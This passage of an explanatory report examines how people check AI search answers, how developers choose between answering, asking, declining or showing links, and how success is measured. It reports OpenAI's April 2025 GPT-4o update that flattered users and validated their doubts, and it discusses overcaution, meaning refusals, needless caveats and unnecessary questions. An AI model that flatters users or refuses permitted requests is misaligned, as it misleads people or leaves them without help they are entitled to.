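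A second experiment, with 120 people, tested colour-coding as a remedy. The researchers marked a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50 percent or less when writing it. One group saw only the red marks, another also saw green marks on the more probable numbers, and a third saw plain text. On a question that the model tended to get wrong, 26 percent of those who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red marks and 58 percent of those who saw both colours.

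The highlighting worked by making people ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw highlighting and whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the difficult question. In the plain-text group, 2 of 19 did so in each case.

The study tested highlighting under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the difficult question, so red highlights tended to mark real mistakes, and a second query would usually correct them. In an ordinary product, a model may assign high confidence to a wrong number and repeat it when asked again. Even in the study's favorable conditions, more than four in ten people who saw highlighting chose the wrong car.

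### Who checks, and whether it helps

Skipping the check often does no harm. In an experiment described in NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to find the best of three smartphones or theme parks. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites the finding that people with ChatGPT visited fewer websites than those with Google and chose no worse.

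Yazan and colleagues then examined what people do when a chatbot is wrong half the time. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, three of which the chatbot answered incorrectly. Each page showed the chatbot's answer with links to sources, and a button that opened a Google search. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether someone checked depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the question. Participants were no more likely to open an ordinary page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, evidently because its wrong answers did not look wrong. Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1 percent of the ordinary pages participants visited.

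These participants probably checked more than people do at home, because they had a search button in front of them, a browser extension recorded their visits and they were paid ten pence per question. About 41 percent of them consulted the web every time, whereas in ordinary use only about 1 visit in 100 leads to a cited source.

Checking did not help much either, since people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which web pages disagree or mislead. For example, they asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Scientists reported this for bottlenose dolphins in 2001 and for Asian elephants in 2006, but the elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly put them first. Someone checking the chatbot's answer of "elephants" could easily find a page that confirmed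 it. At least one entry in the researchers' answer key is also open to dispute, since the year a country first made internet access a basic right depends on what counts as making it one.

People who tended to consult a second AI system were more accurate than those who did not. But they were no more accurate on questions where they used other AI systems more than usual, so their higher accuracy may come from other traits of people who consult a second system.

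Yazan and colleagues also showed half the participants plain answers and the other half the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The friendly style roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer. The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much, by a factor of 1.9, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers treat the result for wrong answers as a specific effect on overreliance, but a simpler reading is that friendliness makes people agree more in general. Only 7 of the 199 mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided what to trust.

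The experiment also found underreliance. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Those who said they trusted chatbots accepted more of both. Participants who were familiar with AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right. The ratings of trust and difficulty are hard to interpret because the researchers collected them afterwards, and someone who has just caught a chatbot in a mistake is likely to report less trust in it.

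How people use an answer may reveal more than what they report. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu, Zhou and others planted misinformation in a model's replies to 77 people. Those who accepted more of it often copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly at the start. Some hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it.

### Errors in plain sight and errors that experts miss

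People do adjust when they can see a system fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts were wrong, which anyone could see by comparing the diagram with the sketch beside it. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

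Participants bid an average of 27 cents for a chance to use the tool after seeing it make one error in ten, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. At the success rates they had seen, that chance would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20, and participants who had seen the fewest errors undervalued the tool most. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may reasonably have expected worse results than in the demonstration.

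Anthis and colleagues predicted that mistakes on easy diagrams would put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but the difference was about a cent and could have been due to chance. This suggests that people respond mainly to how many errors they see. Someone who doesn't notice the errors in AI Overviews could therefore use them for a year and still have a poor idea of how often they are wrong.

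Expertise helps people see hidden errors, but unevenly. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center each chose three papers they had written. They wrote twelve questions about the papers, and a system using retrieval-augmented generation answered them. The scientists first read the answers and commented aloud on whatever seemed wrong, then reviewed them again using a list of questions about particular types of error.

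Without the list, all ten people noticed that the system had misinterpreted something in their papers, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, after seeing mistakes in their own name. According to the study's table, eight found such details with the list, although the study's text names only five.

The likely reason is that scientists can check a claim about an experiment against memory, but few remember page numbers or the codes that identify papers, so an invented one looks real until someone looks it up. In an earlier round of the study, the system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and Table 19 of a paper with four tables. A reader who thought to check could have found either error in seconds.

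The study is small, and some of the improvement may come from reading the answers twice. A comparison group that reread them without a list would have shown whether it did. The study used Mixtral, a small and fairly old model, and current systems probably invent fewer references. That affects how often such errors occur, but not whether a reader would spot one.

Court cases provide evidence from outside the laboratory. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a public database had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026, and judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing invented authorities. Those lawyers had a professional duty to check and a great deal to lose. Nobody knows how many other lawyers found and removed invented authorities before filing, so the database can't be used to calculate how often lawyers miss them.

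### Warnings, wording, highlighting and citations

General warnings are the easiest remedy for a company to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest and most mixed evidence for them. In a randomised trial with medical students, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI generally but did not reduce the influence of the false statements they read. The *Walters* ruling relied partly on such warnings, but a warning can establish what a reader should have believed without much changing what readers do.

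Wording that expresses doubt about one answer is more specific than a warning about the whole product. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and others in which people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The method requires that this confidence reflect how likely the answer is to be right, and users must still decide what to do when an answer is doubtful. Yazan and colleagues describe a study of medical questions by Kim and others, in which an AI search system expressed uncertainty and people could look elsewhere. Those who searched the web agreed less blindly with the AI and were more accurate, but participants with the AI still did worse overall than participants without it.

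Highlighting marks the parts of an answer that the user should doubt. It doubled accuracy in a study by Spatharioti and colleagues, but was less successful in a trial with 400 people by Bo and others, as summarised by Blanchard and colleagues. Participants in that trial solved logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. Highlighting, a permanent disclaimer and a format that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in some conditions. None reliably helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and some participants became more confident after making bad decisions. The tasks may account for the difference between the studies. Someone who doubts the figure given for a car's cargo space can ask again and get a better one, but someone who doubts a step in a logic problem still has to work through the problem.

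Citations have helped users more in experiments than the click data would suggest. In a second study by Kim and others, people relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation only makes it feel complete. The benefit of sources depends on people opening the links, which few do, and on the linked pages supporting the claims, which they often do not. For someone who never clicks, a link may work more like an explanation and make an unchecked answer seem more authoritative.

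The most promising remedy in the review is to tell people where a system tends to fail. Cabrera and others gave users short descriptions of an AI system's typical mistakes in three kinds of task, which helped them find errors and decide when to rely on the system. The scientists' list of error types worked in much the same way. A search engine could similarly advise users to compare a laboratory result with the range on their own report, which would be more useful than a notice that AI can make mistakes.

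Such advice would matter less if people already checked answers on dangerous subjects more carefully than answers on trivial ones. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that tested this by varying the subject, so a company has no good basis for assuming that users check a drug dose more carefully than an actor's age.

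## How developers choose between answering, asking, declining and showing links

Few users check what they read, so it matters how a system responds to a query. It can answer, ask for more information, decline, or show a list of links. Developers decide when it should do each, and the best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how good the links are.

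### An illustration of the choice between an answer and links

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs the user c, and a list of links is worth v, after allowing for the time it takes and the mistakes people make with it. An answer that is right with probability p is then worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than v when

p > (v + c)/(b + c)

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 (b) and showing links is worth 0.6 (v). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1.6/2, or 80 percent. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm (c = 9), the threshold rises to 9.6/10, or 96 percent. A system that is right 90 percent of the time should therefore answer in the first case and show links in the second. These values are invented, and nobody has measured them for real searches.

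Better links raise the confidence threshold for answering. With c at 1, the threshold is 95 percent if the links are worth 0.9 and 50 percent if they are worth nothing. Benchmark scoring rules that reward abstention match the second case, because "I don't know" scores zero. A search engine can usually show useful links instead of answering, so it should need more confidence before it answers.

A bad answer is still unacceptable when the links are worthless. Hardly any serious pages discussed how many rocks to eat, which made the links less useful and a good answer less likely.

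Google shows its usual links below an AI Overview, but this doesn't change the threshold much. People who scroll past the overview get the links either way, so the comparison applies only to people who stop at the overview.

The rule works only if the system can estimate its own accuracy. Suppose it estimates that 96 percent of its answers are right, but only 90 percent are. With c at 9, its answers are worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the user would have done much better with the links. With c at 1, the same answers are worth 0.8 and still beat the links. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage when c is high, which is also when developers most need the estimate.

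### When a question is worth asking

Asking the user for a missing fact can raise the chance of a right answer from p to a higher value, q. It also costs the user some time and effort, k. Asking first is better than answering at once when

(q − p)(b + c) > k

The table uses the same invented values as before, with k at 0.1.

| | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, 80% right | 0.60 | −1.00 |
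| Ask, then answer, 90% right | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Ask, then answer, 98% right | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Show links | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When a mistake would do little harm, asking is the best option even if the user's reply raises accuracy only to 90 percent. When a mistake would do serious harm, asking at that accuracy is much better than answering immediately, but showing links is better still unless the reply raises accuracy above 97 percent. The table covers only systems that always answer after asking. A better system could answer if the reply made the user's case clear and otherwise show links.

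A clarifying question inconveniences everyone who is asked, including people who would have got the right answer anyway. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, a question that corrects the answer for 5 users in 100 gains an average of 0.1 points per user, which the penalty for asking cancels out. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the same question gains 0.5. Trials of assistants that ask for context fit this pattern, since people liked being asked about their symptoms but were neutral about which assistant they would choose next time.

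### Google's rules for showing an AI Overview

Google's published policy includes the same considerations but gives no numbers. In its March 2025 document, Google wrote that overviews should appear where they add something to what Search already offers and where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". The first condition compares the answer with the links, and the second concerns the chance that the answer is right. Google's *AI features and your website* tells publishers that overviews "often don't trigger" because they have to add to ordinary results.

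Google accounts for the harm a mistake could do by setting rules for certain topics. It aims not to show AI Overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous subjects, and they may not appear for breaking news. For searches that could affect someone's health or finances, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, it sets a higher standard for the supporting pages. Many of these overviews also tell people to consult an expert or verify the information.

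Google tightened its rules for showing AI Overviews after the answers about rocks and glue in May 2024. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had not been helpful, and restricted them further for health queries. It also said it aimed not to show them for "hard news topics". It preferred changes that covered many similar queries to fixing queries one by one. In January 2026, however, it removed the misleading overviews about liver tests for the two queries The Guardian had named.

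AI Mode, whose users have chosen generated answers, follows a looser rule than AI Overviews. Google said AI Mode would answer far more queries. It would still show links when confidence in an answer was low, which was most likely for current events, or when a query suggested that someone might harm themselves. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* reports that in May 2026 Google added a box below every overview that takes follow-up questions into AI Mode. A user can therefore move to the looser rule by typing a second question. Users can't turn either feature off, though they have to click to enter AI Mode.

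In the same month, Google made the links easier to reach while still showing the answer. Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* describes a larger row of news articles below the summary, and labels for publishers the user has marked as preferred. The article gives breaking news as an example of a search with this layout, so the limit on overviews about news evidently has exceptions.

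### How Google checks facts and links

Schwartz quotes the account that Google published in November 2026. For an overview, the system first checks that the ranked results are relevant to the query and gives the model extracts from them. The model writes the response, then cites pages that support it, a step Google calls "corroboration". The system then chooses which links to display. Google also describes further checks before the response appears and continuing evaluation afterwards.

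Developers weigh the relevance and quality of links against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources, so the most visible link may not be the one that best supports a sentence.

Google also tries to prevent errors during training. Google's *How we're responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search* (2023) announced training to detect false premises, and work on having models criticise and rewrite their own drafts on sensitive topics. For AI Mode, Google tried to discourage guessing directly by using reinforcement learning to reward statements that the model "knows are more likely to be accurate" and that its sources support. Google reported "major gains" in the factuality of AI Overviews in the same document, but gave no figures.

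### How often overviews appear

Google does not publish the confidence threshold for showing an AI Overview or a list of the topics it restricts, so outsiders have to infer the rules from which queries get one. Xu and colleagues found overviews for 13.7 percent of the 55,393 trending queries they ran in March and April 2026. The rate was 64.7 percent for queries phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the rest. Questions were 8 percent of all queries but accounted for 36 percent of the overviews.

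| Type of query | Share with an overview |
|---|---|
| Begins with "how" | 84.3% |
| Begins with "why" | 73.4% |
| Begins with "who" | 47.9% |
| Two words long | 3.4% |
| Six or more words long | 58.1% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% |
| Science | 39.9% |
| Health | 26.6% |
| Law and government | 9.6% |
| Politics | 7.5% |
| Beauty and fashion | 3.5% |

The high rates for "how" and "why" fit Google's statement that overviews are meant for questions that need information from several sources. The overall rate is a poor estimate of how often people see overviews, because half of the trending queries were about sport and many were only two words long. About 41 percent of searches produced an overview in the browsing that Agarwal and Sen recorded.

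Xu and colleagues see the low rate of overviews for politics as consistent with Google's caution on sensitive topics, and as a sign of undisclosed editorial choices. That is plausible, but the rate alone is weak evidence, because the rate is even lower for beauty and fashion, which is not usually considered a sensitive subject. Trending political searches may often be just a politician's name, which would seldom trigger an overview regardless of Google's policy. A better test would compare political and non-political queries of the same form and length.

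Google's handling of health queries is harder to reconcile with a high threshold. Overviews appeared for these queries at nearly twice the average rate, although mistakes about health can be dangerous. Agnoli and colleagues checked overviews for claims that physicians had warned against and found one in more than a fifth of them. If such an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, Google is either answering below the 96 percent threshold or overestimating its accuracy.

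Overviews also became more common on some days with major events. They appeared for 32.1 percent of trending queries on the day of the Artemis II launch and 22.3 percent on the day the researchers associate with the Oscars. A launch also leads people to ask general questions about the Moon, so the increase doesn't prove that Google broke its rule on news.

Across the 19 categories, Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often overviews appeared and how many of their claims lacked support (r = 0.313, p = 0.192). Overviews were therefore not reliably better supported in categories where they appeared less often. With so few categories, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

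### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Google decides whether to show an AI-generated answer with its search results. A chatbot replies to every message, so its developer has to influence how the model chooses between answering, asking, declining and showing links. OpenAI sets out its rules for the model's behaviour in the Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in Claude's constitution.

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking matches the order in the illustration, but it does not specify how many right answers justify one wrong answer. The December 2025 version gave more guidance, telling the model to express uncertainty when this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior" and to take more care when a mistake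 could have serious consequences.

OpenAI also changed its rule on clarifying questions. In 2024 it wanted the model to ask, rather than guess, when a request in a live conversation was "markedly unclear". Under the 2025 version, the model should usually give a reasonable response, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, as in the second formula. Stating an assumption gives the user only a few more words to read, so the rule makes sense when the user can easily spot and correct a mistake. It is less suitable when the user has to act quickly or doesn't know which facts matter.

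Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It gives more space to the harm of excessive caution, stating that "in most cases, failing to be helpful is costly". The faults it lists include refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, adding needless caveats and assuming bad intentions on thin evidence. On long autonomous tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid stopping to wait for a person, such as by making its choices easy to reverse.

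The constitution also says that Claude should be open about declining instead of quietly giving a worse answer, and should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. Declining does less harm when the user knows to try another source, while a vague reply that resembles an answer may lead them to stop searching.

The two companies agree on most of this. OpenAI also treats excessive hedging and unnecessary disclaimers as faults, and Anthropic also tells its model not to flatter people. They differ more in method. OpenAI relies on specific rules with worked examples, while Anthropic mainly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement.

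Neither approach guarantees the behaviour it describes. Of the factual questions that Claude Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly in October 2026, it answered more than half wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Written instructions also had limited effect in CARE-Bench, where models asked for more information in only a third of the cases that required it.

### Measuring success without clicks

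Developers need some measure of whether their choices help people. Robby Stein of Google calls it a "loss" when an AI answer mixes up information, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences*. But these losses are hard to find and count because people who believe a wrong answer do not report it. Clicks are also no longer a reliable measure of whether an answer helped.

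Microsoft addresses this problem with Session Success Rate (SSR), which Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues describe in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (November 2026). Trained judges watched recordings of 3,216 search sessions, containing 6,904 queries, and decided which had succeeded. A session ended after 30 minutes without activity. The judges considered 53.2 percent of the queries that ended without a click successful, and 6.5 percent of those with a click unsuccessful. The sample contained extra sessions of difficult kinds, so these are not the rates for all searches.

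The researchers then trained models to predict the judges' decisions from people's behaviour. If someone clicks a result, a long visit to the page counts towards success, while a quick return counts towards failure if the person then rewrites the query in a way that suggests they are struggling. If they don't click, time spent on the results page without much scrolling or rewording counts towards success. No single signal is enough, because someone who stays on the page for a long time may be reading an answer or failing to find one. The score for a session is the share of its queries that the system predicts were successful.

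Hwang and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes the system recognises and the share of failures it recognises. Labelling everything a success would score 50 percent. SSR scored 75 percent on individual queries, 68 percent on queries without a click and 68 percent on whole sessions. This is a clear improvement on an earlier rule, which scored 45 percent on queries without a click.

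It still misses many failures. Its balanced accuracy on sessions was 68 percent and its ordinary accuracy was 89 percent, in a sample where 85.3 percent of sessions succeeded. These figures imply that it correctly classified about 98 percent of the successful sessions but only about 38 percent of the failed ones.

Such mistakes also make real changes look smaller. If the system correctly identifies 68 percent of successes and 68 percent of failures among queries without a click, a redesign that raised their true success rate by 10 points would appear to raise it by 3.6. A company with millions of users can still detect a change of that size, but it would understate how many people the redesign helped.

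The researchers also compared SSR with the number of sessions per user, a common sign of whether people return, in 12 experiments where that number had changed significantly. The two measures agreed in seven experiments, disagreed in one and gave no clear result in four. They agreed in six of the seven experiments that changed ranking or presentation, but in only one of the other five.

In one experiment, a new ranking model increased clicks but reduced the number of people who apparently found what they needed without clicking. The change would have looked like a clear gain on a measure based on clicks, but SSR showed no significant overall improvement, and the team investigated further instead of releasing it. Across about 4,000 experiments, SSR detected significant changes about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did. This sensitivity lets Microsoft run more tests with the same traffic,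 but it doesn't show that SSR measures the right thing.

This measure doesn't require the answer to be true, because the judges inferred success from what people did on screen. Many of the failed searches in Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment would probably count as successes under SSR, since someone who accepts a wrong answer behaves much like someone who accepts a right one.

SSR is also least reliable when developers are choosing between showing an answer and showing links. A new layout can change how far people scroll and how long they stay, even if it helps them no more than the old one. Hwang and colleagues therefore don't use SSR when a change affects the data it depends on, and they run it alongside older measures. To find out whether answers are right, a company also needs questions with known answers and people who check the replies.

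### OpenAI's flattering model

Chatbots often have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let developers ask users what they think instead of guessing from their behaviour. Developers can use the ratings in training, but people may approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether something they believe is true, and 40 of them are mistaken. Suppose also that 90 percent of people approve when a chatbot agrees with them, but only 50 percent approve when it corrects them. An honest chatbot gets 74 approvals, 54 from the people who are right and 20 from those who are wrong. A chatbot that agrees with everyone gets 90. Training on approval alone would favour the second chatbot, although it misleads the 40 people who are mistaken.

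OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the new version praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later wrote that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April and restored an earlier version.

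In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so they probably contributed but have not been shown to be the sole cause.

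Before OpenAI released the update, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

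Satisfaction surveys are also a weak measure of accuracy. Agarwal and Sen's participants were about equally satisfied with and without AI Overviews, but we can infer little from that about how many of the overviews were right.

### Voting information and the gap between model and product

Even a developer that tests its model carefully may not have tested the version people use. A chatbot combines a model with instructions, search tools and safety checks. Other companies' software can send text directly to the same model through an application programming interface (API), and those additions may be missing or different.

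For example, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven systems, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, on 63 closely contested races in the American midterm elections of November 2026. The test, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, had collected 151,872 answers by late October. Accuracy varied greatly between systems, and between questions in English and Spanish.

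NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that 14 percent of the chatbots' October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its API. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

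Anthropic had published its own test in April, asking Claude more than 600 questions about the midterms and checking whether it searched the web before replying. Opus 4.7 searched 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95 percent. The test did not measure whether the answers were right. Even if every answer without a search had been wrong, that would account for at most 8 wrong answers in 100. If Claude searched as often in October, most of its errors must have occurred even though it had searched. If it searched less often because the October test used the API, Anthropic's explanation becomes more plausible, but that would not explain similar results on the website.

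The same dispute arose before the 2024 election, when Proof News tested several models through their APIs and found their election answers unreliable. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use the developers' version of its model. The journalists replied that voters may unknowingly encounter these versions in apps and websites built on them. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API later, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

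Testing a model through its API may give inaccurate results for the company's own chatbot, but it is the right test for voters who use other products built on the same model. A company that reports results only for its chatbot leaves those voters out. Testers should therefore state which product they used and whether its search tool and safeguards were on.

### The case against more caution

Declining to answer would have prevented the wrong answers about voting, but developers have been making their chatbots decline less often. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer more questions about the midterms, although a study had found nearly a third of their voting answers incomplete or outdated.

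Voting seems well suited to links because election offices publish the rules and dates themselves. If a correct answer is worth 1, a link to the right office 0.9 and a wrong answer −1, a system should answer only when it is more than 95 percent sure, but the seven systems averaged 86 percent.

But a link helps only people who follow it. If half of them do and the rest give up, the link's value falls to 0.45 and the accuracy needed to justify answering falls to 72.5 percent. A system that is right 86 percent of the time should then answer, unless a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong registration deadline could easily be that harmful, while a slightly outdated list of candidates might not be. How many people follow links therefore matters as much as the model's accuracy, and people who use AI search rarely open the pages it cites.

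There is also evidence that answering political questions can help. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes research on chatbot use around the 2024 general election and its effect on people's knowledge. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports the results: participants learned about as much from chatbots as from their own searches. A chatbot that declined those questions would have taken away a useful source of information.

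The people who most need help may be the least likely to find it elsewhere. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* notes that people with little political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides. The researchers built an AI guide that drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election website, and tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used it rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Their ratings don't prove that it was accurate, but the design shows that developers can restrict a system to a source maintained for the purpose instead of having it refuse to answer.

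A system can also answer and send people to the official page. States United, an American group that works on elections, found that technically accurate answers often didn't direct people to official pages and relied on crowdsourced websites. Adding the official link has almost no downside when the answer is right, and it lets careful users find the mistake when the answer is wrong.

Needless questions can also leave people without help. Someone who wants the opening hours of a polling place may give up if a chatbot first asks about their age, party and voting history, when only their address and planned voting method are likely to change the answer. A person frightened by a symptom may abandon a long list of questions before learning that they should call an ambulance. The assistant should give such urgent advice first and ask for details afterwards.

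A false answer can lead to a screenshot, a news story or a lawsuit, but hardly anyone complains about a useful answer that never appeared. This pushes companies towards too much caution on subjects that attract attention. On everyday searches, they may have an incentive to answer too often, because Xu and colleagues found that Google's own advertisements still appear on pages with AI Overviews, while the publishers lose visits. A developer that wants to know whether it declines too often has to test for this deliberately, for example by answering a random sample of the questions it would normally decline and having experts check the answers before users see them.
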